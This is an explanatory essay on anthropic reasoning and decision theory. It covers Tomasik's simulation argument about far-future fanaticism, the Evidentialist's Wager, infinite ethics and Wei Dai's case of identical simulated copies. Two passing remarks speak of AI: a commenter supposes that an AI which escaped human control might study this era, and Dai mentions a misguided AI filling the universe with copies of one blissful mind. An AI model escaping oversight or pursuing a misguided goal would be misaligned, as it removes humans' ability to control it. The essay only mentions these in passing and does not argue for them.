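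Tomasik's essay does the first calculation with SSA, taking the reference class to be humans who think they are on Earth before space colonisation. He prefers the second, which he bases on Armstrong's anthropic decision theory. In *Anthropics without reference classes*, he objects that reference classes don't correspond to anything physical. The post *[Link] How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* says an important lesson of the essay is that an agent can ask how many copies she is deciding for and what fraction of them are in simulations, instead of asking whether she is in one.

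The argument also works with inexact copies. Suppose human brains are too hard to simulate perfectly, so all simulated people run one decision procedure and real people run a slightly different one, but nobody can tell which one they run. Tomasik gives each procedure a credence of 1/2. Far help is then worth ½ × Nie and near help is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × Nf, which gives the same ratio as before. If every simulated person runs a different procedure, the agent is again a single actor. Tomasik hasn't checked every possible arrangement, but he keeps getting the same answer.

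An agent could double count here by assuming she almost certainly runs the simulated procedure, because nearly everyone does, and also counting the effects of everyone who runs it. With N at a trillion, she would value far help at 10⁻⁸ × 10⁸ = 1 and near help at about 10⁸. She would then prefer near help by a factor of 100 million, although a plan made in advance for both kinds of people would treat the two as equal.

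### Doubting that there are any simulations

So far, the agent has known what f is. A defender of far-future fanaticism might reply that there is a reasonable chance nobody runs these simulations. If so, the agent is on the real Earth, and she can do far more good by influencing the far future than she ever could by helping in the near term. The far future should therefore still dominate her calculation.

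Tomasik says this reply might work for someone who considers herself a single copy, but it fails for someone who decides for all her copies, because near-term help could then do enormous good too. He thinks his argument matters even if the simulation hypothesis has only a 1% or even 0.01% chance of being true.

The agent's rule for self-locating credence also matters here. Suppose the prior probability is 99% that there are no simulations and 1% that f is 10⁻⁴, with N, i and e as before.

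| How she sets her credence | Whose help she counts | Value of far help ÷ value of near help |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, with Tomasik's reference class | Her own | About 100 million |
| SIA | Her own | About 100 |
| Prior probabilities only | All her copies' | About 100 |
| SIA | All her copies' | About 1 |

With SSA, she remains about 99% confident that she is on the real Earth, and the fanatic's reply succeeds. With SIA, the 100 million simulated Earths outweigh their low prior, and her credence in being on the real Earth falls to about one in a million. If an agent counts all her copies and uses only the prior probabilities, she values near help at 0.01 × 10⁸, or about a million, and reaches the same ratio as the SIA agent. The last row shows double counting again, which removes nearly all the effect of the low prior on simulations.

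So Tomasik's two routes give different results when f is uncertain, unless the single actor uses SIA or a wider reference class. If the class includes everyone in the far future, SSA gives the same result as SIA in this example, for the same reason that adding bystanders moved SSA's result towards SIA's in the example of the coin and the machines.

### How common the simulations might be

The exact ratio also equals ie/(f + 1/N). Tomasik's argument has force only if f is much larger than 1/N, and he thinks 1/N is perhaps less than 10⁻³⁰. If f is zero, the ratio is Nie, which again scales with the full size of the future.

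The full essay has different letters and allows for alien civilisations, so its counterpart of f covers simulations of any planet that is about to colonise space. Tomasik assumes that simulators simulate each kind of civilisation in proportion to how common it is. His estimates are as follows:

| Quantity | Estimate | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| i (T in the essay) | 10⁴ | Perhaps 0.01% of future experience is 10⁸ times as intense as ordinary experience today |
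| e (D in the essay) | 10⁻³ | A factor of 0.1 for not knowing whether an act will help or harm the far future, and 0.01 because later generations may undo it |
| f (F in the essay) | 10⁻⁶ | Perhaps 10⁻⁴ of future experience is in simulations of ancestors, and 1% of those cover the right period |

These give a ratio of 10⁷, which makes far help about ten million times better than near help. That advantage is large, but far smaller than the roughly 10³¹ that the same i and e would give without simulations. Tomasik warns that his inputs are rough guesses, which he set higher than his median estimates because extreme possibilities can dominate an expected value.

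Near help is better only when f exceeds ie. With Tomasik's estimates, ie is 10, and f can't exceed 1, so far help is better by at least a factor of about ten no matter how common the simulations are. To prefer near help, one has to be more pessimistic than he is about steering the far future, or expect future experiences to be less intense. The example with the tie assumed both. Tomasik acknowledges that without the penalty e, far help would clearly be better.

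f could also be much smaller than his estimate. Hanson guesses what future simulators will want from what people simulate now, but most simulated characters today are in games that look nothing like their makers' history. It's hard to be confident about the interests of a civilisation with vastly more computing power. Preston Greene gives a more specific reason for doubt. A civilisation deciding whether to create simulations has to consider the risk that doing so will get its own world terminated, and this might make them a bad bet.

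Tomasik grants that the fraction f could be below 10⁻¹⁵, but he thinks some civilisations would probably value simulations of their ancestors for their own sake, however much computing power they had. He guesses that this keeps f above something like 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻²⁰. If f is 10⁻²⁰, though, his other estimates imply that helping the far future is 10²¹ times better than helping in the near term, which seems close enough to fanaticism for most practical purposes.

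Perhaps there are few simulations because nearly all civilisations die out before they can run any. That doesn't help the fanatic much, since humanity's own future would then probably be short too.

### Simulations that last

If simulations run for as long as real civilisations, each copy has a far future to influence, so the benefits of helping the far future are multiplied along with the near-term benefits. Tomasik thinks such long simulations are unlikely to be typical. Among computer processes and companies, there tend to be many short-lived ones and a few long-lived ones. A long simulation also drifts further from the history it is meant to reproduce. Any simulations run by civilisations inside it have to be smaller or shorter, because they share the same computing power.

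He also points out that a civilisation with N units of computing power can't simulate more than N units of far future, and would probably simulate much less. So influence on simulated futures can at most roughly double the value of far help, unless aliens are unusually keen on simulating humans. Long simulations weaken the argument more, because they make f small. If the present period takes up only 10⁻²⁰ of each simulation, a given amount of computing produces very few copies of people who think they live in that period.

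A copy in a short simulation might still affect the outside world by teaching the simulators something. Tomasik finds this argument weak. Simulators who wanted to learn about the universe could do better with advanced AI than with a world full of primates. If they were studying how civilisations develop, one simulation among thousands would tell them little, like one answer in a large survey.

### Simulations with missing people

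Hanson noted that simulators can save effort by leaving most of the world out. A simulation of a party might last one night and contain only the guests and a few people visible from the building. Trying to help the poor in Ethiopia would achieve nothing in such a simulation, because "there is no Ethiopia".

Tomasik's f excludes these sparse simulations and counts only those that include most of the people and animals who seem to exist. Suppose there are 20 sparse simulations without wild animals for every full one. A single actor is then about 21 times less likely both to be somewhere she can help wild animals and to be on the real Earth, so the ratio of far help to near help for wild animals doesn't change.

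The sparse simulations do affect whom she should help now. Her help reaches a friend in the same room in all the simulations, but reaches wild animals in only one in 21. A commenter on the forum post *Is Our Universe A Newcomb's Paradox Simulation?* makes a similar point, but thinks someone who is unsure how detailed most simulations are should still act altruistically.

In the extreme case, a simulator could run about 7 billion simulations of one person's mind with the computing power needed to simulate everyone's. Tomasik doesn't think this justifies much selfishness. Few simulators would be interested in one particular person, and it may be hard to fake her friends convincingly without simulating them and their friends too. He accepts only a slight bias towards people she can observe directly.

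### Acts that change the number of simulations

The calculation assumes that the agent's choice doesn't affect how many simulations there are. Tomasik raises a worrying exception. He wants to reduce the suffering of wild animals, and one way is to have fewer of them. But a simulated Earth with fewer animals may take less computation, so the simulators may run more simulations.

In his example, a simulated Earth begins with 10,000 units of animal experience for each unit of human experience. People then cut the animal experience by 90%, to 1,000. If simulators use all the freed computing power to run more Earths, the number of Earths rises by a factor of 10,001/1,001, or about 9.991. Total animal experience falls only from 10,000 to 9,991, a reduction of 0.09%.

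Tomasik gives several reasons why the problem might not be so bad. Most of the computing may go to simulating weather, rocks and water, in which case removing animals saves little. Simulators doing research may not need more simulations just because each one takes less computing. Some kinds of help, such as less painful slaughter of farm animals, barely change the amount of computing needed.

The forum post suggests a link in the other direction. If people work for the far future, civilisation survives and runs simulations, so they are probably in one. If they live for pleasure, civilisation collapses and there are no simulations. The commenter replies that simulations of this period could exist either way, because aliens or an AI that had escaped human control might want to study it. The commenter also thinks CDT and EDT would recommend the same choice here.

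### What simulated help is worth

Someone might doubt that simulated people are conscious, or care about them less. Let w be the value of a simulated experience relative to a similar biological one, and suppose that nearly everyone in the far future is digital. Near help is then worth 1 + wNf and far help is worth wNie. As long as wNf is much greater than 1, w cancels and the ratio of far to near value is still about ie/f. With N at a trillion and f at 10⁻⁴, that holds until w approaches 10⁻⁸. If w is even smaller, near help is worth more, because both w and e discount far help until it is worth less than helping the biological people on the real Earth.

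Tomasik replies that someone who doesn't care about simulated people should also care less about the far future. This reply works less well for someone who expects most future people to be biological, since she would discount near-term help repeated across simulations without discounting the far future. He makes a similar point about a proposal to give people less moral weight, or measure, when it takes a longer description to locate them in the universe. The proposal would reduce the value of helping simulated copies, but also of helping many of the minds in the far future. He rejects the view that identical experiences count only once. That view would favour helping the far future if future minds are more varied than the copies.

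In the final version of the essay, which the Center on Long-Term Risk updated in March 2018, Tomasik still expects far help to be better, though by much less than a fanatic would think. He says someone who simply maximises expected value might do mostly far-future work, but he favours a mixture of near help, far help and research into how they compare, because he isn't confident enough in his estimates to rule out that near help is better.

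## Correlated choosers across a large universe

Tomasik's second calculation is for an agent who accepts that she decides for all her copies. An agent who follows CDT doesn't accept this, but she can hardly be certain that CDT is right. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that an altruist with even a little doubt about CDT should usually act as EDT recommends if the universe contains enough people who choose much as she does.

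Their main example, Moral Newcomb, replaces the money in Newcomb's problem with medicine. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a predictor expected the chooser to take only Box B, and nothing if the predictor expected her to take both. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and each dose saves one life.

### From 8.8 lives to 1,025 strangers

Under EDT, the two options are worth

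Box B only: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9 lives

both boxes: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1 lives

so taking one box is better by 8.8 lives. Under CDT, taking both is better by exactly 1 life, because the contents of Box B are already fixed. These differences are the "stakes" for each theory.

Suppose the chooser has a credence of 1% in EDT and 99% in CDT, and weights the stakes by those credences. One-boxing gets 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 and two-boxing gets 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so she takes both boxes. She would one-box only if the stakes for EDT were more than 0.99/0.088 = 11.25 times as large, or more than 99 lives.

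Other people facing the same problem can make up the difference. When one of them takes one box instead of two, the expected number of lives saved rises by 8.8. If the chooser's own one-boxing raises the probability of this by one percentage point, each such person adds 0.088 lives to her sum for one-boxing under EDT. She needs another 99 − 8.8 = 90.2 lives for her options to tie, which takes 90.2/0.088 = 1,025 people. With one more person, EDT favours one-boxing. If the others were exact copies of her, each would add the full 8.8 lives and eleven would be enough.

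The calculation uses a measure, M, rather than a count. M is the sum, over everyone else, of how much her one-boxing raises the probability that they one-box. The stakes for EDT are 8.8 × (1 + M), and she should take one box if M is greater than 10.25. The stakes for CDT stay at 1 life, because her choice doesn't affect what the others do.

MacAskill and colleagues think there will be plenty of correlated choosers. They cite Bostrom's estimates that the Earth could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives, and that the future could contain 10³⁴ or even 10⁵⁴ life-years if people settle space or become digital. Even if only one in a trillion of those 10¹⁶ people ever faced a problem like Moral Newcomb, that would be 10,000 people.

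One percentage point each is a stronger assumption than it looks, though. Suppose she starts with no idea how common one-boxing is and treats her own choice as one more response to a poll. After she has seen n other people choose, her choice shifts her prediction about each remaining person by 1/(n + 3). That is one percentage point if she has seen 97 choices, but only about a millionth if she has seen a million. In the second case she would need over ten million correlated choosers. Bostrom's estimates allow for that many too, but the number she needs depends heavily on what she already knows about how people choose.

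### Weighing one theory against another

Weighting the theories by credence is a substantial assumption in itself. MacAskill had proposed it in 2016 as "meta decision theory", under which an agent chooses the act with the highest value of

MEV(a) = c × EEV(a) + (1 − c) × CEV(a)

where c is her credence in EDT, and EEV and CEV are the expected values that EDT and CDT assign to the act. The wager doesn't need this exact formula. It needs only the claim that an agent should hedge, so that high stakes on one theory can outweigh a higher credence in the other. Someone could reply that she should just do whatever the correct theory recommends.

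To motivate hedging, MacAskill and colleagues describe a case where Box A certainly holds $980,000 and Box B holds $1,000,000 or nothing, again with a 99% reliable predictor. Under EDT, taking only Box B and taking both boxes are each worth $990,000. Under CDT, taking both is better by $980,000. Even someone who is 90% confident in EDT should surely take both, because she loses nothing under EDT by doing so. If Box A is empty instead, the options tie under CDT and taking only Box B is better by $980,000 under EDT, so someone who is 90% confident in CDT should take only Box B. Neither theory alone explains both recommendations.

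Intuitions also seem to follow the stakes. Suppose a perfect predictor puts a million doses of the cure in an opaque box if she expects one-boxing, and a transparent box holds a stick of gum. Most people would leave the gum. Now suppose the transparent box holds a million doses, and the predictor puts another million doses and the gum in the opaque box if she expects one-boxing. Taking both boxes seems right, because one-boxing risks a million lives for a stick of gum. In both cases, EDT recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking both. MacAskill and colleagues also report an experiment in which people were more likely to one-box when more was at stake for EDT.

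Their last argument involves a $5 book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct. The chooser in Moral Newcomb will forget the book right after her decision. Not buying it seems reckless when lives are at stake. But if EDT is correct, buying the book and then one-boxing is worse than just one-boxing, and if CDT is correct, buying it and then two-boxing is worse than just two-boxing. So if she ought only to follow the correct theory, she ought not to buy the book.

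The case with $980,000 and the book show at most that an agent's uncertainty about decision theory matters to what she should do. The further claim that a credence of 1% can overrule one of 99% has to rest on the intuitions about stakes. Hedging also leads to a regress. An agent who is unsure how to choose between EDT and CDT should presumably also be unsure whether to hedge, so she needs a third-order theory, then a fourth-order one, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume that it has a solution.

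### One scale for both theories

To compare 8.8 lives under one theory with 1 life under another, the agent needs a common unit. Finding one is a notorious problem in ethics, because a utilitarian and someone who believes in absolute duties value different things. But EDT and CDT use the same formula for expected value and differ only in the probabilities that go into it.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that outcomes should have the same values under EDT and CDT, because a decision theory is supposed to tell people how to act on the values they already have. An altruist can take those values from her ethical theory. For an agent with no such external source, they use a theorem by James Joyce that derives probabilities and values from preferences. They construct this agent's values from her preferences under a trivially true supposition, where EDT and CDT should not differ.

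One might object that a common scale unfairly favours EDT. A similar objection arises when comparing total and average utilitarianism. If one sets their units equal in a world with one person, giving everyone in a world of n people an extra unit is worth n under the total view and 1 under the average view. An agent who hedges between the two views will nearly always follow the total view, and some philosophers take this as a reason to reject that way of setting the units.

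MacAskill and colleagues reply that a common scale can also lower the stakes for EDT, as in a case they call Evil Twin. Box A holds $10,000 for an effective charity, and Box B holds either $20,000 for the same charity or nothing. The predictor is 99% reliable. The chooser has an evil twin who faces the same problem with half the money and always makes the same choice as her. The twin gives his money to an anti-charity, and each dollar it receives cancels one dollar given to the charity.

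Without the twin, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $20,000 = $19,800 under EDT, and two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $10,000 + 0.01 × $30,000 = $10,200, a difference of $9,600. The twin does $4,800 more harm when he one-boxes than when he two-boxes, so the stakes for EDT fall to $4,800. The stakes for CDT stay at $10,000.

With two evil twins like him, the options tie under EDT. With five, EDT favours two-boxing by $14,400, which is more than the stakes for CDT, but the theories now agree. If there were instead a single good twin with the same half-sized boxes, EDT would favour one-boxing by $14,400.

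Evil Twin shows that the scale doesn't favour EDT by definition, but MacAskill and colleagues think such cases are "few and far between", so in practice EDT would still usually win. A better defence of the scale is that the chooser in Moral Newcomb cares about lives whichever decision theory is right, and a life saved doesn't become worth less to her if she decides that CDT is true. Total and average utilitarians, by contrast, disagree about what is valuable, so someone has to choose a scale for them.

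### Who has to care, and about what

The chooser has to be an altruist because the extra lives are somewhere else. If she wanted the doses only for her own family, the other choosers' successes would add nothing, and the stakes for EDT would stay at 8.8 doses. She could, however, care about the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives rather than the total. If her choice doesn't change how many people ever live, averaging divides the stakes for both theories by the same number, so their ratio stays the same.

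Correlation can also change how an altruist treats risk. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, argues that, on plausible empirical assumptions, EDT requires risk neutrality in moral decisions. In an invented example, an agent can either save one person for certain or take a 10% chance of saving eleven. If she dislikes risk, she may prefer the certain rescue. But if a million copies of her face the same choice, and their gambles succeed or fail independently, then under EDT she compares a million people saved for certain with about 1.1 million, give or take a few thousand. The gamble is almost sure to save more people, so even a very cautious agent takes it.

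### Choosers who cancel each other out

So far M has been positive, but other people's choices can also count against one-boxing. An anti-correlated chooser tends to take two boxes when the agent takes one. An evil twin makes the same choice as the agent but wants the opposite result. Both enter M with a minus sign. If M is −1, one-boxing and two-boxing tie under EDT, so the decision depends only on CDT, which favors two-boxing. If M is below −1, two-boxing is better under both theories.

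MacAskill and colleagues think an agent can infer by standard induction that correlated choosers outnumber anti-correlated ones, unless she has some reason to consider herself special. They add that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence, so anyone who rejects the inference should expect anti-correlated choosers to outnumber correlated ones. Someone who is virtually certain of EDT should then take both boxes in Moral Newcomb, a result they find about as startling as their own conclusion.

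An exact balance in the universe would be a surprising coincidence, but that doesn't settle much, because the agent's decision depends on what she expects M to be. For the correlated choosers to change the stakes, she needs a reason to expect a positive or a negative M. If she thinks M is equally likely to be a million or minus a million, her expected M is zero and the stakes for EDT are 8.8 lives, as if she were alone.

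With those numbers, even a probability of just 50.001% that M is positive gives M an expected value of 20, which is enough for her to take one box. Her decision is therefore very sensitive to her vaguest opinions about distant strangers. *Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom 2011) discusses a similar problem with remote possibilities of infinite value. Bostrom thinks it would be almost miraculous if an agent's hunches about these possibilities cancelled exactly, but he also thinks a drastic choice is harder to defend when only a hunch supports it.

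There are better reasons to expect M to be positive. The agent knows of one person, herself, who combines her way of choosing with her values, and doesn't know for certain of anyone who combines it with the opposite values. Evolution may also push intelligent creatures towards some shared values, such as preferring happiness to suffering. These reasons seem to justify a small lean towards a positive M, which is enough for the wager if the universe is very large.

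Investigating how common one's values are could itself change M. Suppose an agent and her evil twins all investigate this. If most people share her values, she learns this, while her evil twins learn that they are in the minority. They now have different evidence, so her choice may tell her little about theirs, which would remove some of the negative terms from M.

### The termite letter

Critics of EDT object more directly that the theory gives such bad advice elsewhere that it deserves no credence. Their usual example is XOR Blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares use to argue that people can systematically exploit EDT agents. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and very accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true. He writes to ask her for $1,000, and explains that he sends the letter only if she has termites or will pay,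 but not both.

Once the homeowner has the letter, paying is evidence that she has no termites and refusing is evidence that she does. An EDT agent compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and pays. But paying doesn't affect whether she has termites, so owners who would pay lose as much to termites on average as owners who would refuse. If half of all houses have termites, owners who would pay also lose an extra $500 on average, because they get the letter whenever their houses are sound.

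MacAskill and colleagues say the wager works for any theory that sometimes disagrees with CDT because of non-causal correlations between choosers, not just for EDT. They mention FDT, which recommends refusing to pay. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, accept that EDT is flawed but deny that Newcomb's problem shows it, because two rival theories, FDT and Cohesive Decision Theory, also recommend one-boxing. So someone can reject EDT because of the letter and still have some credence in a theory that recommends one-boxing.

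Switching to functional decision theory (FDT) changes the count, because 1,025 strangers with a slight tendency to choose as the agent does may not run her decision function, and eleven who do run it would be enough.

Giving EDT exactly zero credence is also hard to justify. With a billion choosers correlated at one percentage point each, a credence of one in ten million is enough for the wager. Bad results in particular cases don't easily justify a credence below that, since CDT also gives bad results in some cases. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a multi-stage problem where EDT predictably does worse than CDT, but he also says that for almost any two theories there are cases where one does better on average.

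The letter may be a bigger problem for hedging than for EDT. Suppose the homeowner has a credence of 1% in EDT and 99% in CDT. Paying is better by $999,000 under EDT and worse by $1,000 under CDT. Weighted by her credences, the gain (0.01 × $999,000 = $9,990) exceeds the loss (0.99 × $1,000 = $990), so she pays, even though she is 99% sure that paying is a mistake and the case involves no correlated choosers. She would pay at any credence in EDT above 0.1%. She could avoid this by hedging over policies before any letter arrives, because at that stage EDT also recommends a policy of refusing. But MacAskill and colleagues apply their conclusion to individual acts across a wide range of decisions, and here that seems to cost her money.

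### When the sum has no end

Several leading theories in cosmology imply that the universe is infinite and that every physically possible arrangement of matter occurs infinitely many times. There would then be infinitely many exact copies of the chooser in front of the same two boxes. The total number of people saved would be infinite whether each copy one-boxes and saves ten people or two-boxes and saves one, and in standard cardinal arithmetic the two infinities are equal. Subtracting one from the other doesn't give EDT any definite stakes, even though adding copies seems to make the wager stronger.

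A writer can avoid the problem by assuming a finite number of agents. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) makes this assumption in its model of EDT agents who have different values and compromise with each other because their decisions are correlated. The paper acknowledges that the assumption is problematic, because an infinite universe is the most likely way for the world to be large enough for such cooperation.

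MacAskill and colleagues instead adopt a rule they call "Expected Catching Up", which Frank Arntzenius proposed in 2014, building on work by Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan. The rule uses a sphere that is centred on the agent and grows without limit. One act is better than another if, beyond some size, the expected value inside the sphere is always higher for the first act.

With perfect copies, the rule is easy to apply. If a sphere contains n copies, including the chooser herself, the stakes inside it are 8.8n lives for EDT and 1 life for CDT. At a credence of c in EDT, one-boxing is better within the sphere when

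c × 8.8n > (1 − c) × 1

For c = 1%, this holds in every sphere with at least 12 copies. For c = one in a billion, the sphere must contain about 114 million copies. A large enough sphere always exists, so any credence above zero is enough. The exact scale no longer matters either, because even if a life counted a thousand times as much under CDT, a larger sphere would compensate.

Anti-correlated choosers don't change this as long as the correlated ones outnumber them in every sphere beyond some size. But the result then depends on where people are. Suppose there are two correlated choosers for every anti-correlated one, spread evenly through space. Both groups are infinite, so one can rearrange the same people until, in every large sphere, those who benefit from anti-correlated choosers outnumber those who benefit from correlated ones two to one. Everyone's life is as good as before, but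 the rule now favours two-boxing.

This conflicts with the Pareto principle, which implies that two worlds are equally good if they contain the same people and each person is equally well off in both. In *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, Askell (2018) argues that any ranking of infinite worlds should respect Pareto. According to MacAskill and colleagues, she shows that accepting Pareto and some other plausible assumptions makes a great many infinite worlds incomparable. They therefore conclude only that someone who wants to avoid widespread incomparability will probably accept a view that supports the wager.

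Someone who accepts that some infinite worlds are incomparable may be left with CDT's advice. Whatever is in Box B, taking both boxes saves one more person and has no causal effect on anyone else in the universe, so it is an improvement by the Pareto principle alone. But she may have no way to rank the world where all the copies one-box against the world where they all two-box, since these are two very different infinite worlds.

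Tarsney and Wilkinson argue in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that, on many ways of extending total value to infinite worlds, people who can affect only a finite part of the universe can reason as if only that part existed. They think an act with infinite predictable effects is improbable but possible, and would raise serious unsolved problems. For an EDT agent with infinitely many copies, almost any ordinary decision would have the evidential counterpart of such effects.

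### Acting as a whole class

Bostrom considers infinitely many copies while addressing a different problem. He also uses an infinite universe in an argument about whether identical brains have separate experiences, but the problem here is ethical. If the world already contains infinite happiness and infinite suffering, a person who can help only finitely many others doesn't change either total. A theory that ranks acts by the total value of the world then implies that what anyone does makes no moral difference, which Bostrom calls "infinitarian paralysis".

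CDT might avoid the problem by letting an agent consider only the changes she causes, which are normally finite, but Bostrom raises two objections. First, she would have to do good even when it doesn't make the world as a whole better, which is awkward if her reason for doing good was to improve the world. Second, she should give some credence to physical theories on which she could affect infinitely many people, which makes her expected effects undefined again.

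Bostrom calls one of the repairs he considers "class action". The agent thinks of herself as the aggregate of all her physical copies throughout the universe, which he writes as "YOU". One copy who saves a drowning child does a finite amount of good, but if all the copies save drowning children, YOU save infinitely many. Bostrom notes that EDT supports this view, because each copy's decision is evidence about the others'. Causal decision theorists won't accept that argument, but he suggests they could adopt the idea as a moral principle, just as they could adopt the principle of following whatever rules would have the best results if everyone accepted them.

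To avoid the paralysis, class action has to be combined with a different way of adding value, because the total value of the world is undefined whether one person acts or infinitely many do. One option is to measure the density of value, which is the average amount per unit of space and time in a universe that is roughly uniform on large scales. If each very large volume v contains one copy of the chooser, the density rises by 10/v when every copy one-boxes and by 1/v when every copy two-boxes. Density also needs class action, because a single person who saves one extra life adds only a finite amount, which averages out to zero over an infinite volume.

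The other option uses hyperreal numbers, an extension of the ordinary numbers that includes infinite ones of different sizes. To value a world, one lists the total value inside larger and larger regions. If each region contains one more copy than the last, universal two-boxing gives the list 1, 2, 3 and so on, which defines an infinite number ω. Universal one-boxing gives 10, 20, 30 and so on, which is 10ω. One extra life from a single act raises ω to ω + 1. So one person's act can change a world's value, and class action is optional. As with density, a world's value depends on how people are arranged in space. For some pairs of worlds, the ranking also depends on an arbitrary choice in constructing the numbers.

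Bostrom argues that class action also reduces the risk of fanaticism. Any theory that lets infinite values outweigh all finite ones runs this risk, because a remote chance of infinite value can justify terrible sacrifices. Without class action, the relevant possibilities are strange ones, such as descendants who learn to create infinitely many people. Class action strongly links ordinary acts, such as saving a drowning child, to an infinite good, and this outweighs the weak links to the strange possibilities. He warns that the advantage disappears if the agent also considers higher-order infinities, and suggests ignoring those.

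The infinite version of the wager has its own fanaticism problem. MacAskill and colleagues say that the hyperreal approach would support their position, and with perfect copies the stakes are 8.8ω lives for EDT against 1 for CDT. Any credence in EDT that is a positive real number, even one in a trillion trillion, is then enough to make the chooser give up the certain dose.

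## A hundred synchronised simulations

The evidentialist's wager adds up the lives that an agent's copies save in different places. But if the copies live in identical surroundings, the people they save are also copies of one another, and it's less clear that saving a hundred of them is a hundred times as good as saving one. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* (Wei Dai, 2009) describes a case that isolates this question.

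Omega, a powerful and truthful being who often appears in such puzzles, tells a woman that she and all other humans live in a simulation. A hundred identical copies of it are running in different parts of the real universe. They began with the same data, follow the same deterministic program and never communicate, and their hardware is so reliable that they will almost certainly stay in step until the universe ends. But the organisation that maintains them has nearly run out of money. It has two options:

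- **A:** Shut down 99 of the simulations and keep one running until the end of the universe.
- **B:** Stake the remaining money on a fair gamble with a 1% chance of winning. A win pays for all hundred simulations, and a loss means shutting them all down.

The organisation is indifferent between A and B, so Omega lets the woman decide. Her copies hear the same offer and give the same answer.

Let V(k) be the value of keeping k simulations running, with V(0) = 0 and V(1) = 1. Then A is worth 1, and B is worth 0.01 × V(100). If value is proportional to the number of copies, V(100) is 100 and B is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1, so the options tie. If identical copies count only once, V(100) is 1 and B is worth 0.01, so A is worth a hundred times as much.

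On one of many intermediate views, each extra copy is worth 90% of the one before, so a hundred copies are worth about 10 and B is worth 0.1. A is better whenever V(100) is less than 100. Even someone who values every copy after the first at 99% of a full simulation should choose A, though only just. We can therefore learn little from a preference for A about how steeply a person discounts copies. We could learn more by raising the chance of winning in B until the person was indifferent between A and B. If that happened at 10%, a hundred copies would be worth ten times as much to them as one.

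### Why keep one copy for certain

Dai prefers A and guesses that most people would. He calls the intuition behind this "identical copy immortality". Extra copies of him add little value, and destroying some of them loses little as long as one survives. He thinks the same intuition explains why people see little value in a universe that a misguided AI has filled with copies of one blissful mind.

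Utilitarianism seems to imply that a hundred lives are worth a hundred times as much as one, even if they are identical, because it values each individual independently and adds up the results. Dai arrived at the case by comparing this with expected utility theory, where the value of what happens in one possible world doesn't depend on what happens in the others. He thinks the hundred simulations are a case where treating individuals the same way looks wrong. Egoists have a similar problem. If a hedonist cares only about her own pleasure, it isn't obvious whether a second copy of her doubles it.

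A commenter on the post gives an argument for A. The woman's own simulation has a 1% chance of surviving under either option, but the chance that at least one copy survives is 100% under A and 1% under B. So even if she only suspects that the survival of some copy matters, she loses nothing by choosing A. This argument depends on the gamble being exactly fair. If the chance of winning were 2%, someone who adds up copies would value B at 2 and A at 1. An agent unsure whether to add copies or count them once, who valued a single simulation equally on both views, should then choose A only if her credence in counting once was above about 0.505.

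Other commenters attribute the preference to ordinary caution, since a cautious person may prefer a certain gain to a 1% chance of a gain a hundred times larger. But people are usually cautious with money because the first $100 is worth more to them than the last. Anyone who explains caution about simulations the same way has to say why the hundredth simulation is worth less than the first, which is the point in dispute. Some people may dislike risk for its own sake. But they should then be just as cautious about a hundred simulations of different people, so this can't explain why anyone would prefer A more strongly when the simulations are identical.

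Another reply defends the organisation's indifference. Suppose Omega adds that somebody else is running 50 more copies, which will certainly continue. Someone who adds up copies values A at 51 and B at 0.01 × 150 + 0.99 × 50 = 51. Someone who counts them once values both options at 1. If value rises with the square root of the number of copies, A is worth 7.14 and B is worth 7.12, compared with 1 and 0.1 in the original case. All three views now give little or no reason to prefer A.

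The commenter who proposed this also argues that in a large enough multiverse, some copies of our world are bound to continue anyway, so indifference was right. To check that this doesn't prove too much, the commenter considers a third option, where the organisation turns everything off and spends the money on a good time. That still seems worse than A or B. But this check works only for someone who adds up the value of every copy. If 50 other copies are safe, that person ranks A at 51 and the third option at 50, while someone who counts all the copies as one has no reason to care whether the organisation's last simulation survives.

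Another commenter says that the preference for A is only self-interest, because people care more about their own survival than that of a perfect copy. But the woman's own simulation has the same 1% chance of surviving either way, so A is better only if she cares about copies of herself, or about her world as a pattern. One reader thought B was obviously right, because dooming 99 simulations for certain is worse than a gamble in which everyone lives or dies together.

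### One stream of experience or two

Dai's preference would make sense if the hundred simulations contained only one set of experiences between them, as Unification implies. Bostrom (2006) argues for the opposite view, Duplication, in *Quantity of experience*. He imagines two brains in exactly the same physical state, each of which would produce a certain experience if it existed alone. If both exist, there might be two experiences that feel exactly alike (Duplication) or one experience with two physical bases (Unification).

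Bostrom argues that the answer to this question affects what people should do and believe, so the dispute isn't only about words, even though everyone agrees on the physical facts. The question is separate from personal identity, because one person could perhaps have two identical experiences at once, or two people could share one.

If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain, so there is no pain-based moral objection to making the copy. Bostrom finds it implausible that torturing someone could be less wrong because an exact copy of the resulting brain state exists elsewhere. A commenter on Dai's post disagreed, and thought that torturing fifty synchronised copies was no worse than torturing one.

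Intuitions about pain may differ from intuitions about survival. Suppose the hundred simulations contained nothing but pain. Counting them once would then favour B, which has a 99% chance of ending all the pain, over A, which would end none of it. Someone who adds would again be indifferent. B's appeal is easy to see in this version, but it is harder to believe that shutting down 99 of the simulations for certain achieves nothing, as Unification implies.

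The infinite universe gives Bostrom a more sweeping version of this argument. In such a universe, every possible human brain state almost certainly exists somewhere, so under Unification every possible human experience exists whatever anyone does. Nobody can cause any pain or pleasure, and an ethics that is concerned with people's experiences has nothing left to say. Under Duplication, a person who hurts someone does add a new experience of pain. (Duplication doesn't solve the problem of infinite totals.)

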